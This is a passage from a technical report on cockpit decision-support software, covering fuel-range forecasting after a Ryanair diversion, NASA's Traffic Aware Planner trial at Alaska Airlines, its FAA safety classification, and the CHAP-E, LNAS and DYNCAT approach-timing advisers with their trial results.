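Nobody was hurt, and the fuel figures themselves caused no trouble. The FMS prediction was only 63 kg out. It was a good answer that came too late, because the crew asked for it after the Edinburgh approach had failed. A planning assistant could have run the same calculation in the background before that approach, and for several airports at once. The pilots never considered Newcastle, which is about half as far from Edinburgh as Manchester is. The AAIB attributed this to high workload and stress, and thought that the earlier choice of Manchester may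 have influenced them, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Letadlu Ryanairu po třech nezdařených přistáních téměř došlo palivo*. Newcastle's weather and its willingness to take the flight would still have needed checking. (How software can rank such airports is the subject of a later section.)

### A range of arrival fuel and a latest decision point

Before the Edinburgh approach, the flight had two likely outcomes. It could land there with about 2,200 kg of fuel, twice the final reserve, or go around and reach Manchester with 300 or 400 kg. If the chance of going around was 30%, the average arrival fuel was about 1,650 kg, which is well above the reserve but matches neither outcome. A planning assistant that displayed this average would have reassured the crew when they most needed to know that they might land at Manchester with far less than the reserve.

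Showing only the forecast for a landing at Edinburgh would have been little better, because it gave the crew no grounds for declaring a fuel emergency. A useful display would show a range of fuel figures for each outcome, and the chance of each outcome if the software can estimate it reliably. Winds and routing account for some of the spread, perhaps a hundred kilograms on a short leg, but the difference between landing and going around was over 1,800 kg.

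The pilots also needed to know their latest decision point, the last moment at which they could try one option and still have enough fuel for the next. The flight had 2,164 kg of fuel when it broke off the approach at Edinburgh and 363 kg when it landed at Manchester, so it used 1,801 kg in between. To land with the reserve of 1,101 kg intact, it would have needed 2,902 kg when it broke off the approach, 738 kg more than it had. The latest decision point had therefore passed before the approach began. From then on, the crew could either land at Edinburgh or use part of the reserve to reach Manchester.

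An assistant could have given the warning while the crew were waiting for Edinburgh to reply, in words such as "if this approach fails, Manchester is below final reserve". Those five minutes of waiting alone used around 180 kg of fuel at the holding rate. The crew might still have chosen Edinburgh, but the warning would have given them a concrete reason to press Manchester again, look at Newcastle, or reconsider an emergency call. The assistant would also have needed Manchester's refusal as an input. If it still counted Manchester as available, its decision point would have been wrong even with a good fuel model.

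The chance of a failed approach is the hardest part to estimate. Approaches flown in the same storm are not independent, so each failure raises the estimated risk for the next. Suppose 60% of approaches fail on half of stormy evenings and 5% fail on the other half. Before the first approach, the risk of failure is about a third. After two failures, the evening is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and the risk on the next approach is close to 60%. Moving to another airport reduces that risk only to the extent that the weather there is different.

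Airports also tend to refuse diversions on such days, because many aircraft are looking for somewhere to land. On 21 December 2023, a Boeing 787 was holding for Manchester in high winds when its commander decided to divert to East Midlands, which refused the aircraft for lack of capacity. The AAIB found that the aircraft then went to Birmingham, abandoned its first approach after meeting windshear, and landed on the second attempt with less than its final reserve fuel. AAIB (2016) describes a regional jet that could not land at Dublin in high winds in November 2015. It diverted to Belfast, where bad weather delayed its approach, and it also landed with less than its final reserve fuel.

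### Checking the forecasts against past flights

Developers could test such forecasts on the recordings airlines hold of thousands of flights. They would stop each recording at a fixed point, for example 30 minutes before the planned landing, and give the software only what the crew could have known at that moment. That includes the weather forecast available then, since using the actual later weather would make the software look far better than it is. The software would then predict a range for the fuel left on arrival, and the developers would compare it with the amount in the tanks on landing. If the software gives 90% ranges, about nine flights in ten should fall inside them. The ranges should also be narrow enough to help the crew, since a range from empty to full tanks would always include the correct amount.

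As with contingency fuel based on past flights, the weakness is that most of those flights had ordinary weather. If 100 of 10,000 flights are in storms, and the ranges cover 91% of the ordinary flights but only half of the stormy ones, overall coverage is still 90.6% and the software passes. Developers therefore have to score the stormy flights separately, but there are few of them. They need about 300 stormy flights, none with arrival fuel below the range, to show with 95% confidence that this happens on no more than one such flight in 100. A small airline would need other airlines' data to reach 300.

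Recordings of past flights also show only what crews chose to do. Developers can use the Ryanair recording to test a prediction for Manchester but not for Newcastle, because the flight didn't go there. They can check the predicted fuel burn to Newcastle against other flights and the predicted weather against reports from the airport, but they can only guess whether Newcastle would have accepted the flight. A recording also doesn't show how the pilots would have responded to a warning.

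Replaying the known emergencies is still worthwhile. A developer could pause the replays of the Ryanair and 787 flights before the approaches that failed and check whether the software warned that a failed approach would take them below reserve. But an assistant that issued the same warning on every windy day would also pass that test, so the replay has to include the many storm diversions that ended with a normal landing, to count how often the assistant would have warned crews unnecessarily.

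## Advice on fuel-saving route changes: NASA's Traffic Aware Planner

Fuel emergencies are so rare that an airline could hardly measure whether a planning assistant prevents them. Route advice is easier to study because crews can use it on most long flights and the airline can measure the fuel used. NASA's Traffic Aware Planner (TAP) is a tablet application that recommends route or altitude changes during climb and cruise. Alaska Airlines tried it on passenger flights in 2018 and 2019. In the procedure NASA calls Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests (TASAR), the software finds a better route, the pilots request it, and air traffic control decides whether to approve it.

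Pilots already request route and altitude changes, but mostly by rule of thumb, as Underwood and Ballard (2021) explain in *Environmental Benefits Assessment of the Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests Concept*. Pilots assume that flying straight to a waypoint further along the route saves time, and that a higher altitude saves fuel once the aircraft is lighter. They know little about the traffic and airspace limits that controllers must consider, so some requests are refused, and crews who are refused too often may stop asking. The rules of thumb can also be wrong, since a shorter track into a strong headwind may burn more fuel than a longer one around it.

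### How the software finds a route

TAP reads the aircraft's position, speed, weight and planned route from the onboard computers. A receiver picks up the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. An internet connection supplies wind forecasts, reports of storms and turbulence, and the hours when restricted areas are active.

The software then generates variations on the current route. A variation might leave the route at one waypoint, pass through another and rejoin further on, or it might keep the same track but climb. TAP predicts the aircraft's path, time and fuel for each variation. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which scores a batch of candidates, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them to make a new batch, and repeats the process. According to NASA, it processes 400 to 800 candidates a minute. The search can miss the best possible route, but a recommendation only needs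 to improve on the current one. The pilots see options that change the track, the altitude or both, each with its predicted effect on time and fuel.

Screening for traffic is harder because nobody knows exactly where another aircraft will be in 20 minutes. TAP therefore surrounds each predicted path with a region of uncertainty and looks for overlaps. The method comes from a 2006 paper listed in *Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests (TASAR) Technology Transfer Document Summary* (Wing, Harrison and Wang, 2018). It detects every conflict as long as both aircraft stay inside their regions. Wider regions make that more likely but also rule out more good routes. The method does not protect against an aircraft that turns unexpectedly or does not broadcast its position, and US rules did not require the broadcasting equipment until 2020.

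### From suggestion to clearance

Crews use TAP above 10,000 feet and away from the busy airspace around airports. They choose an option, discuss it, and check it against the FMS and the weather radar. Some airlines also want them to consult the dispatcher, who follows the flight from the ground. They then radio the request to the controller in the usual words, without mentioning the software. The controller approves, amends, postpones or refuses it, and the pilots change course only with approval.

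Pilots can also use TAP to check a route change that someone else suggests. If a controller offers a shortcut, the pilots can enter it on the tablet and may find that the wind makes it not worth taking. Jared Woodward, who managed the programme at Alaska Airlines, says in the airline's *Taking new roads in the sky* that the tool also lets crews confirm that they are already on the best route.

### Simulator experiments and research flights

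The avionics maker Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa ran two simulator experiments for NASA. According to Koczo's *TASAR Certification and Operational Approval Requirements* (2015), the aim was to assess how TAP affected workload and situation awareness, and whether pilots understood its features. Koczo and Wing (2013) reported in *An operational safety and certification assessment of a TASAR EFB application* that the first reactions were positive. NASA then redesigned the display substantially and used the second experiment to test the new version and its training course. To suit airlines' schedules, it later cut the course from an average of 55 minutes to 30.

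According to NASA, a dozen pilots gave feedback in the Iowa simulator. That is enough to find a confusing button, but too few to show that the application never distracts a crew from something more important. Even if an engine fault had appeared while each of the 12 pilots was using TAP, and all 12 had noticed it promptly, the true share of pilots who would miss it could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Tests of the routes can't measure this risk, because a crew absorbed in saving 100 kg of fuel could overlook a fault even if every route on the screen was perfect.

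Research flights followed in a Piaggio Avanti, a small twin-propeller business aircraft. *Traffic Aware Planner (TAP) Flight Evaluation* (Maris and colleagues, 2014) describes the first series, flown in November 2013. On the first flight, from Virginia to Kentucky, the controller approved a shortcut that the test pilot said saved four minutes. In a second series, pilots rated their own workload and situation awareness, while researchers in the Atlanta and Jacksonville control centres studied what made requests acceptable to controllers. The flights showed that the procedure worked with real controllers. The pilots' ratings are weaker evidence, because a pilot who has missed something often doesn't know it.

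### Running the software with its display off

Before Alaska Airlines pilots saw any advice, TAP ran on the airline's passenger flights with its display off and recorded what it would have recommended. *Initial Implementation and Operational Use of TASAR in Alaska Airlines Flight Operations* (Wing, Burke and colleagues, 2018) describes 166 of these runs, on flights to 26 airports. This method tests an adviser on real data without any risk to the flight, and it revealed several faults in TAP that earlier tests had not.

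Engineers had already found on the ground that the installation plan left out a connection to the computer that measures airspeed and altitude. They took some of the missing data from the FMS and calculated the rest, including the Mach number, which is speed relative to the speed of sound. In flight, these data were noisier than on the research aircraft. Whenever the Mach number changed by 0.01, TAP treated the change as a new plan by the pilots, discarded its routes and started again, so it seldom produced advice. Noise in the rate of climb sometimes made TAP predict that the aircraft was about to descend.

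The fuel reading caused another fault because it changed in steps of 40 pounds (18 kg). TAP predicted the fuel for the current route and for the alternative at slightly different moments. If the reading changed in between, the predicted saving jumped by 18 kg. The engineers corrected the software and tested it by replaying the recorded flights. As with the wrong temperature at Belfast, the fault came from the data, not the main calculation. It also depended on the particular aircraft, so an airline has to repeat such tests when it installs an adviser on a new aircraft type.

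The team also checked TAP's fuel predictions against the airline's flight plans by subtracting TAP's percentage error in burn rate from the plan's. Over 11.7 hours of flight, the average difference was −0.01, so TAP was about one percentage point worse. Its ground speed predictions were as good as the FMS's over about 54 hours. TAP roughly matched tools the airline already trusted, but a difference near zero could also mean that both predictions were equally wrong.

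Small errors matter because the savings are small. The 737-900ERs in the trial burned 912 US gallons an hour, or about 2,770 kg. With two hours left to fly, a 2% error in the burn rate amounts to 110 kg, nearly as much as TAP saved on an average flight. Most of the error cancels when TAP compares two routes. If it overestimates the fuel for both by 2%, a true saving of 120 kg appears as about 122 kg. An error in the wind forecast may not cancel, since the new route passes through different air. The accuracy check covered only stretches on which the aircraft kept its planned route and altitude, so it could not show whether the savings from a change were real.

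### What the airline trial saved

The trial with pilots ran from 24 July 2018 to 30 April 2019 on three aircraft, according to Henderson, Wing and Ballard (2019) in *Alaska Airlines TASAR Operational Evaluation*. Analysts compared flights on which crews made requests prompted by TAP with flights on which it ran out of the crew's sight. They paired flights of similar length on nearby dates, and compared each with its own flight plan:

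saving = (actual − planned, without advice) − (actual − planned, with advice)

Suppose both flights in a pair are planned to burn 5,000 kg over the relevant part of the route. The flight without advice burns 5,020 kg, 20 kg over plan, and the flight with advice burns 4,900 kg, 100 kg under plan, so the saving is 20 − (−100) = 120 kg. This subtraction allows for the shortcuts and detours that crews would have flown anyway. The analysts took the planned figures from the airline, not from TAP, so any overestimate by TAP of the burn on the original route could not inflate the saving.

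Underwood and Ballard give these average savings per flight:

| Who operated TAP | Flights of 2 to 4 hours | Flights over 4 hours | All flights over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the trial | 29.3 gallons (89 kg) | 57.1 gallons (173 kg) | 38.9 gallons (118 kg) |
| Trained technical pilot in a front seat | 67.8 gallons (206 kg) | 131.0 gallons (398 kg) | 74.5 gallons (226 kg) |

The overall saving is about 1% of the fuel for a three-hour flight. Technical pilots, an airline's specialists in equipment and procedures, operated TAP from a front seat on 24% of the flights. On the other flights, an intern, a NASA researcher or a technical pilot sat behind the crew and passed suggestions forward. If the overall average is right, these other flights saved only about 28 gallons each. Flight length does not explain the difference, because the savings with a technical pilot in front were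 more than twice the average in both length groups.

Underwood and Ballard therefore consider 38.9 gallons a conservative estimate for regular use. They may be right that advice works better when the person reading it is also flying the aircraft. But technical pilots know the equipment unusually well, and Woodward, who ran the programme, was one himself. An ordinary pilot with half an hour of training might save less fuel than the technical pilots did.

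The savings were also uneven. Many flights saved nothing, so the average depends heavily on the few that saved a lot. To estimate the uncertainty in the emissions figures, the analysts drew 10,000 new samples from the recorded flights and repeated the calculation for each. This shows how much the result could vary by chance, but it cannot correct for having unusual pilots in the trial.

Earlier simulations had predicted savings of 50 to 550 pounds (23 to 250 kg) per flight, and the trial average falls near the middle of that range. Henderson (2015), in *Annualized TASAR Benefit Estimate for Virgin America Operations*, predicted that Virgin America, which later merged with Alaska, would save about 25,000 gallons per aircraft per year. Underwood and Ballard scaled up the trial results to 180 Alaska aircraft and estimated savings of 4.7 million gallons a year, or 26,000 gallons per aircraft.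 The two per-aircraft estimates are close, but they describe different fleets, and the second is extrapolated from three aircraft.

TAP would save ten US airlines an estimated 55.7 million gallons of fuel a year in total. This estimate assumes that other airlines' routes offer the same opportunities, and it ignores competition between aircraft. When only three aircraft have TAP, a controller can often give them the altitude with the best wind, but if 50 crews ask for the same altitude at once, most will have to accept something else.

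Since the trial, the software company APiJET has taken the first commercial licence for the technology. Airlines' published fuel figures give little evidence of what such advice saves on its own. Alaska Airlines reports that its fuel efficiency programme saved more than 9.3 million gallons in 2025, 38% more than the year before, through a range of operational measures. The scaled-up TAP estimate would be half of that total, but the total cannot confirm the estimate because it includes savings from other measures. The evidence for the cost-index adviser that Jeppesen sells in 2026 has a similar problem, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker than a comparison of paired flights.

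### Why a failure counts as minor

NASA wanted a tool that airlines could adopt soon and cheaply, as shown by the title of *Developing an Onboard Traffic-Aware Flight Optimization Capability for Near-Term Low-Cost Implementation* (2013), by Wing, Ballin and colleagues. The cost depended largely on how the FAA would classify a failure of TAP. Koczo and Wing concluded that a failure would probably have no safety effect, and at worst a minor one, so TAP could run as a type B application on a portable device. Both had a stake in the answer, since Wing led the project at NASA and Koczo worked for its contractor Rockwell Collins. But FAA staff agreed in a preliminary review, and their feedback settled the classification as "minor".

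In August 2017, the FAA approved Alaska's use of TAP as a type B application without certifying the software that chose the routes. The partners also obtained three certificates for changes to the aircraft, which covered the new tablet hardware, its link to the internet equipment and its link to the collision avoidance unit. The internet link needed a certificate because it joined the cockpit to a network that passengers also use.

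The "minor" rating is reasonable given how crews request a route change, a process that Koczo's *Analysis of Operational Hazards and Safety Requirements* (2013) examined. The strongest barrier to a bad recommendation is the controller, who can refuse the request if TAP proposes a route through other traffic or a restricted area. The controller uses separate equipment and is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Because the crew don't mention TASAR, the controller also has no reason to assume that software has already checked the route.

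Suppose, using invented numbers, that TAP proposes a route with a dangerous conflict once in 1,000 flight hours, that pilots always request it, and that controllers overlook one such conflict in 10,000. A dangerous clearance would then occur once in ten million flight hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure, even if pilots caught none of the conflicts. TAP screens for traffic so that controllers will approve more requests, and safety does not depend on that screening.

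Avoiding storms is mainly the crew's responsibility, and they can check a route against the onboard weather radar and the view from the window. The crew and controller may both miss a route that wastes fuel, but the consequences are small. If a change burns an extra 300 kg instead of saving 100 kg, the aircraft loses as much fuel as it burns in six or seven minutes of cruise. The FMS will show the lower arrival fuel once the pilots enter the new route, and they can ask for the old one back. If TAP stops working, they continue on the route they loaded fuel for.

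The comparison with the FMS is the barrier most likely to weaken over time, because pilots may stop making it after a few hundred good suggestions. The rating can remain valid as long as the controller still checks for traffic and the crew still make their routine fuel checks.

### If the same software advised on reserves or an emergency

Suppose TAP told a crew holding outside a busy airport that they could wait another 15 minutes and still reach their alternate with the final reserve intact. It could use the same fuel model and data. Controllers do not know how much fuel is in the tanks unless the crew tell them, so they could not catch a mistake. Only the pilots could keep dangerously wrong advice from leading to a fuel emergency, and they would have to catch it as reliably as the controller in the invented example above.

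The other barriers would be weaker too. Pilots could compare the advice with the FMS, but TAP takes its fuel reading from there, so a faulty gauge would make both wrong. Ignoring the tablet would no longer be a safe default, because an aircraft in a hold burns fuel while the crew decide. Errors would no longer cancel as they do when comparing two routes, because the crew need to know how much fuel will be left. A 4% error over two hours of cruise is about 220 kg, which would have been six minutes of the 30-minute final reserve for the Ryanair 737 that landed at Manchester.

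A developer could not reuse the 2013 rating for this function. The FAA's limit applies to the effect of a failure, and an error that is harmless in a suggested shortcut may be hazardous in an estimate of how long the crew can wait. To keep the application on the tablet, the developer would have to add a check that did not rely on TAP's fuel data, or limit the application to displaying figures that the crew already use. Otherwise, the application would need certification as part of the aircraft.

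In an emergency, even route advice would lose many of the checks that guard against mistakes. Pilots must get approval for non-emergency route changes, as Tech Briefs explains, but in an emergency they may have to turn before contacting the controller. The controller will also try to grant whatever they request, so nobody on the ground is likely to question a poor choice. The pilots have less time to compare the advice with the FMS or call the dispatcher. The advice itself may be worse, because a model of a 737 with both engines working will not correctly predict the speed, altitude and fuel burn of one with a failed engine. TAP also searches for the route that saves the most fuel, time or money, but the crew may need a longer route that keeps a suitable runway within reach.

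NASA's longer-term plans would remove the controller's check from normal flights as well. *The TASAR Project* (Wing, 2019) presents TASAR as a first step towards aircraft operators managing their own flight paths, with responsibility shared among the aircraft in the airspace. In such a system, TAP's traffic screening would help keep aircraft apart, and a failure of that screening could be catastrophic.

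## Advice on when to act in descent and approach: CHAP-E and LNAS

Pilots can consider a route suggestion from TAP for several minutes and lose at most a little fuel. Advice on when to slow down, extend the flaps or lower the landing gear goes out of date much faster, and it comes during one of the busiest parts of the flight. Two planning assistants give this kind of advice by predicting the aircraft's position and speed over the next few minutes. NASA's CHAP-E gives pilots a window of time for each action, and its developers tried it on simulated approaches. LNAS, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), shows the best moment for each action, and airline crews have used it on scheduled flights.

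### Losing height and speed together

An airliner begins its descent with far more height and speed than it can land with. By about 1,000 feet above the runway it should be stabilised, which means on the correct path, at landing speed, with flaps and gear extended and thrust steady. If it isn't, the crew should normally go around. Engineers add height and speed together by expressing both as a height:

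energy height = altitude + speed² ÷ (2 × gravitational acceleration)

By this formula, slowing from 220 to 170 knots removes as much energy as descending about 860 feet. An aircraft on a normal three-degree path descends about 320 feet per nautical mile, so it would need nearly three nautical miles to descend that far.

A crew that slows down too early has to add thrust to reach the runway, while one that slows down too late has to use speed brakes (wing panels that add drag and noise) or lower the gear early for its drag. *Validation of an airline pilot assistant system for low-noise approach procedures* (Jäger, Zellmann and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of several thousand approaches to Frankfurt. On a fifth of them, crews lowered the gear seven nautical miles or more from the runway, well before they needed to.

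### CHAP-E's plan and its windows

Checklists help little with timing. The landing checklist confirms that the gear is down, but it doesn't tell pilots when to lower it. *CHAP-E*, a 2018 paper by Benton, Smith and colleagues, describes a display that tells pilots when to take such actions. The name stands for Cockpit Hierarchical Activity Planning and Execution. The hierarchy divides the whole flight into tasks such as taxiing and flying. Flying is divided into phases from take-off to landing, and the approach phase into single actions, such as setting the flaps to 20 degrees. The developers wrote these hierarchies by hand. The software fills in the details during the flight, because it cannot plan an approach before controllers have assigned a runway.

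The plan for an approach to San Francisco contains four kinds of statement. Events are things the software should detect, such as the aircraft crossing a waypoint. Actions are things the pilots must do. Requirements are conditions that must hold over a stretch of the approach. For example, the airspeed must stay between the landing reference speed and the maximum for the current flap setting. Contingencies are remedies for a broken requirement, which for airspeed means using the speed brakes.

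That contingency shows how hard such plans are to validate. The published extract does not distinguish between flying too fast and flying too slowly, although the requirement covers both. Speed brakes help when an aircraft is too fast but are dangerous when it is too slow. The extract is only about a fifth of the full plan, which may well separate the two cases. But software that followed the printed rule exactly would pass verification and could still recommend the wrong action.

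Most actions depend on events, because wind and speed change when an aircraft reaches a given point. CHAP-E converts the events into times and gives each action a hard window and a narrower preferred window that follows standard procedures. The plan will probably fail if an action is taken outside its hard window.

The table gives a worked example for "gear down" on the San Francisco approach. The times are illustrative and based on an assumed flight time of 90 seconds from the point where the crew sets flaps 20 to the waypoint AXMUL, where the final approach begins.

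| Time point | Rule in the plan | Example | On the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | None for the gear | Any time before | Nothing, to avoid clutter |
| Preferred earliest start | Flaps set to 20 | 0 seconds | Green bar begins |
| Preferred start | Immediately after the flaps | 0 seconds | Magenta arrow |
| Preferred latest start | Crossing AXMUL | 90 seconds | Bar turns amber, and a voice says "gear down" |
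| Latest start | 1,500 feet above the runway | 100 seconds | Amber bar ends |

The last interval, from AXMUL to 1,500 feet, lasts about ten seconds at 150 knots. AXMUL is about five nautical miles from the runway, where an aircraft on a three-degree path is just over 1,600 feet up. A crew relying on the spoken warning would have to hear it, agree with it and move the lever in those ten seconds. If they missed the limit, the software would search for a contingency or a new plan.

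The windows also affect each other. In the plan, the crew selects the final flap setting after lowering the gear, and only once the aircraft is slow enough. If the crew lowers the gear late, the aircraft slows down later and the flap window opens later. That window still closes at 1,000 feet, so the crew has less time to set the flaps.

### Recomputing the windows

To find the hard limits, CHAP-E uses a fast simulator called the Trajectory Prediction System. It takes the aircraft's current state, the weather and the planned actions, and simulates a simplified model of the aircraft in small time steps. At each step it calculates how quickly speed, height and position are changing and updates them. It uses simple rules to predict how the autopilot and autothrottle will behave. The simulator outputs a predicted state for every second of the approach.

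CHAP-E checks this prediction against the requirements. If the planned timing would violate one, it shifts the windows by a fixed amount and reruns the simulation. The cycle repeats every second during the flight.

A five-minute projection takes about 60 milliseconds, so the computer can run about 16 a second, one after another. Five remaining actions have ten hard limits between them, and finding each limit may take several projections. Benton and colleagues acknowledge that continuous recalculation may be impractical, and consider a coarser search that becomes finer when something unexpected happens. But the windows are then least accurate just before the software detects the unexpected event.

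### What CHAP-E showed and what was unfinished

CHAP-E's software can carry out a plan itself or only monitor the pilots. When carrying out the plan, it flew a simulated Boeing 777 through the complete San Francisco approach and landed it. When monitoring, it followed the pilots' actions and warned when an action was late. A more general version of the plan worked for other airports and runways.

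The tests show that the plan language can describe a whole approach in enough detail to fly it. They provide little evidence about safety with a crew, because the paper gives no results comparing pilots with and without the display. A simulated landing also cannot show how closely the predictions match a 777 in real wind.

Automatic plan generation was still under development. It matters most when something breaks, because a handwritten plan is then least likely to fit. *Cockpit Activity as Hierarchical Activity Planning and Execution*, a set of slides by Benton, Smith and Kaneshige on the same project, gives an example in which the anti-skid brakes fail during an approach to a runway with only medium braking. The software advises a go-around and a longer runway. It then predicts that traffic delays and low fuel make a second approach unwise, and recommends a diversion. For new routes, the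 developers had connected CHAP-E to another NASA program, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which a later section covers.

### How LNAS plans a low-thrust approach

LNAS, the Low Noise Augmentation System, runs on a tablet connected to the aircraft's data. It is designed to keep the engines at idle until the aircraft is stabilised at 1,000 feet, without speed brakes if possible. A planning module works backwards from that point to produce an ideal path. A second module simulates the flight forwards from the aircraft's actual position, using a detailed model that includes the aircraft's movement and rotation. This module applies operating rules, such as lowering the gear only after the second flap setting, and updates the recommended points as conditions change.

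The display shows pilots both paths in a side view of the approach and marks where to slow down, extend flaps and lower the gear. If the aircraft has too much energy, the display also shows how many knots too fast it will be at 1,000 feet and where to use the speed brakes.

A controller may tell the crew to slow from 220 to 170 knots several miles before the planned point. If the crew hold their height while slowing, the engines can stay at idle, and the height they keep makes up for the lost speed. LNAS recalculates the path to do this. CHAP-E has a broader purpose, since it covers forgotten actions and changes of plan, but LNAS has been tested far more on real aircraft.

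### The flight trials

Results for fuel and noise come from four sets of flights and a simulator experiment with DYNCAT, a later version built into the FMS.

| Trial | Approaches with and without advice | Average fuel saving | Noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 2016, research A320 | 74 in total | About 10% over the last 25 nautical miles | Up to 2 dB |
| Zurich, 2019, research A320 | 43 and 27 | 8.9 kg over 50 km | Up to 1.8 dB on average at one site |
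| Zurich, 2022, scheduled A320neo flights | 12 and 11 | 8.8% over 30 nautical miles | Not measured |
| Frankfurt, 2019–2025, scheduled A320-family flights | 140 and 140 | 8.2 kg over 20 nautical miles | 0.5 to 2 dB in peak level |
| DYNCAT, simulator | 12 and 12 | 5.2 kg | Up to 1.5 dB, calculated |

Seventeen pilots from four airlines flew DLR's A320 in normal traffic at Frankfurt in 2016. Controllers gave the aircraft no special treatment and restricted its speed on nearly two-thirds of the approaches. The pilots said LNAS was particularly useful in tailwinds and under speed restrictions.

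The 2019 Zurich trial had a clearer comparison group. According to DLR's *LNAS pilot assistance system enables quieter and more fuel-efficient landing approaches* (2020), 14 airline pilots flew with LNAS and nine without it. All had to fly as quietly and economically as they could, with a DLR test pilot in the other seat. Each approach began at 7,000 feet and 220 knots. The LNAS group never used the speed brakes, and its loudest approaches were up to three decibels quieter than the other group's.

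Microphones at six sites recorded the noise. Jäger and colleagues found lower average levels with LNAS at five of them and a negligible increase of 0.1 dB at the sixth. The largest reductions occurred where crews usually lower the gear. Approaches with LNAS also varied less, though a few of the quietest were flown without it.

Some of the difference may come from the pilots. The LNAS group had practised with the system in a simulator, while the others received instructions shortly before the flight. The others might have done better if they had practised the same approach without LNAS. Also, only 23 pilots flew the approaches, so one unusually skilled pilot could affect several results.

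DLR estimated that the saving of 8.9 kg would amount to about 500 tonnes of fuel a year across all Swiss A320 flights, or 3,000 tonnes if crews used LNAS from cruising altitude. The larger estimate is much less certain because the trial did not test descents from cruise.

### From research flights to airline service

In 2022 Swiss International Air Lines used LNAS on scheduled flights. Gerber, Goetz and colleagues compared 12 of these flights with 11 that flew the same fixed approach route without it, and with 547 ordinary arrivals. On the assisted flights from the southwest, pilots began slowing down within a band only two nautical miles wide. They almost never had to level off, and they used speed brakes earlier and higher up, where noise matters less.

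The 8.8% fuel saving was not statistically significant. If LNAS made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about 16% of such comparisons. The assisted flights used 6.1% less fuel than the ordinary arrivals. Together, these figures imply that the unassisted flights on the special route burned about 3% more than ordinary arrivals, even though their pilots were trying to save fuel. The unassisted flights also tended to have less energy 30 miles out, so they needed more thrust from there. Part of the apparent benefit of LNAS may therefore come from this difference in starting energy.

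The largest comparison comes from Lufthansa flights to Frankfurt. *Long-term operational evaluation of the low noise augmentation system (LNAS)* (Goetz, Sachs and colleagues, 2025) compared 140 assisted and 140 unassisted flights in similar conditions, selected from more than 16,000. The assisted flights used 8.2 kg less fuel per approach, a saving of about 4% over the last 20 miles. The crews may have differed, however, because pilots who use LNAS may already be more interested in saving fuel. Still, the result is close to that of the 2019 Zurich trial, which has different weaknesses, so a saving of 8 or 9 kg per approach is plausible. This is much smaller than the 118 kg per flight that TAP's trial found for route changes.

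Lufthansa Group's *Impact, risk and opportunity management* reports that the airline also tested an LNAS function for departures on its A330s in summer 2025.

### DYNCAT: the same idea inside the FMS

Pilots using the tablet must look away from the main instruments and type in information that the FMS may already hold. The DYNCAT project, which DLR ran with the avionics maker Thales and others, instead put the advice into an experimental FMS and the main cockpit displays. Bauer, Abdelmoula and colleagues tested this system with 12 pilots in a fixed simulator (*Improved configuration management for greener approaches*, 2025).

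Controllers often direct aircraft off the published route with a series of headings, which leaves the FMS without a complete path to the runway. The project focused on this problem, which ordinary FMS predictions handle badly. DYNCAT first calculates a path that rejoins the route as soon as possible, then adjusts it to match the remaining distance once the controller states it. It then marks where to extend the flaps and gear, using a different colour where the aircraft will also need speed brakes.

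The pilots flew a shortcut that left the aircraft with too much energy. Without DYNCAT they burned 273 kg of fuel on average, with a standard deviation of 19.4 kg. With it they burned 5.2 kg less on average, and the standard deviation fell to 4.6 kg. If the runs are treated as independent, the uncertainty in the average saving is about 5.8 kg, more than the saving itself. The evidence that DYNCAT reduced variation is much stronger. It made the approaches more alike, mainly by preventing those with high fuel burn, but the results are too uncertain to establish that it saves fuel on average.

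Bauer and colleagues also mention a potential saving of 11%, but this compares the best DYNCAT run, at 243 kg, with the average run without it, so a typical crew should not expect to save that much. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded the project, reports noise reductions of up to 1.5 dB. Between 12 and 15 miles from the runway, however, the DYNCAT flights were louder because they were flying faster to save fuel.

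The simulation had no wind, and most of the volunteers had technical or training roles and knew Zurich well. These conditions may have made the unassisted approaches better than usual, which would have reduced the measured benefit. The lack of wind also removed one of the main causes of bad predictions.

### Workload and following the advice

Pilots liked LNAS, but the trials hardly measured workload. After the 2019 flights, the two groups answered different questions, so their answers can't show whether LNAS made the work easier. Gerber and colleagues considered a detailed assessment impractical on airline flights, so they relied on pilots' comments. Many pilots said their workload fell because they only had to check the descent plan on the tablet instead of building one from scratch.

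Checking a plan is less work than making one, but it can lead to automation bias, because a pilot who has not worked out the descent may have no figure to compare with the recommendation. Some pilots reported that LNAS had taught them to manage energy better even when flying without it, which would reduce this risk. These trials did not test whether pilots would notice a wrong recommendation.

Evidence on how closely pilots followed the advice is mostly indirect. The Swiss crews slowed down within a narrow band, which suggests that they followed it closely. The 2019 noise study is less informative because the researchers excluded flights on which the pilot departed from the procedure, a controller's speed instruction overrode the advice, or something happened that LNAS could not yet handle. This left 43 of the 57 assisted approaches.

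These exclusions make sense for measuring how quiet a correctly flown approach can be, but the excluded flights are the more informative ones about safety. Testing whether the assistant helps crews in service would mean including all 57 flights and counting the problems that occurred.

### When the prediction is wrong

Errors mostly cancel when TAP compares two routes, but not in timing advice, because the aircraft has to reach a specific point at a specific speed. The distance left to fly matters most. If a controller's shortcut removes five miles, an aircraft that was on a three-degree path is now 1,600 feet too high. Jäger and colleagues excluded approaches on which the crew entered the remaining distance while the aircraft was still turning, because this produced false predictions. The controller's figure may have been correct, but LNAS could not use it properly during the turn.

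The 2022 trial avoided most of this problem by giving crews a fixed route to the runway. That is unusual at Zurich, where the DYNCAT team found that 97% of 667 earlier arrivals received at least one instruction on direction. The consistent results on the fixed route may not carry over to ordinary arrivals. Bauer and colleagues also concede that DYNCAT's benefits depend heavily on accurate information from controllers.

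Wind errors have a similar effect. LNAS estimates the wind along the rest of the descent from the wind at the aircraft and on the ground, so it can miss a strong layer in between. An unexpected 20-knot tailwind lasting three minutes would carry the aircraft one nautical mile further than predicted, leaving it about 320 feet too high. If the crew then returned to the path without adding drag, the excess height would become roughly 20 knots of extra speed. Wind reports from the aircraft ahead would help, and the DYNCAT team proposes sharing them.

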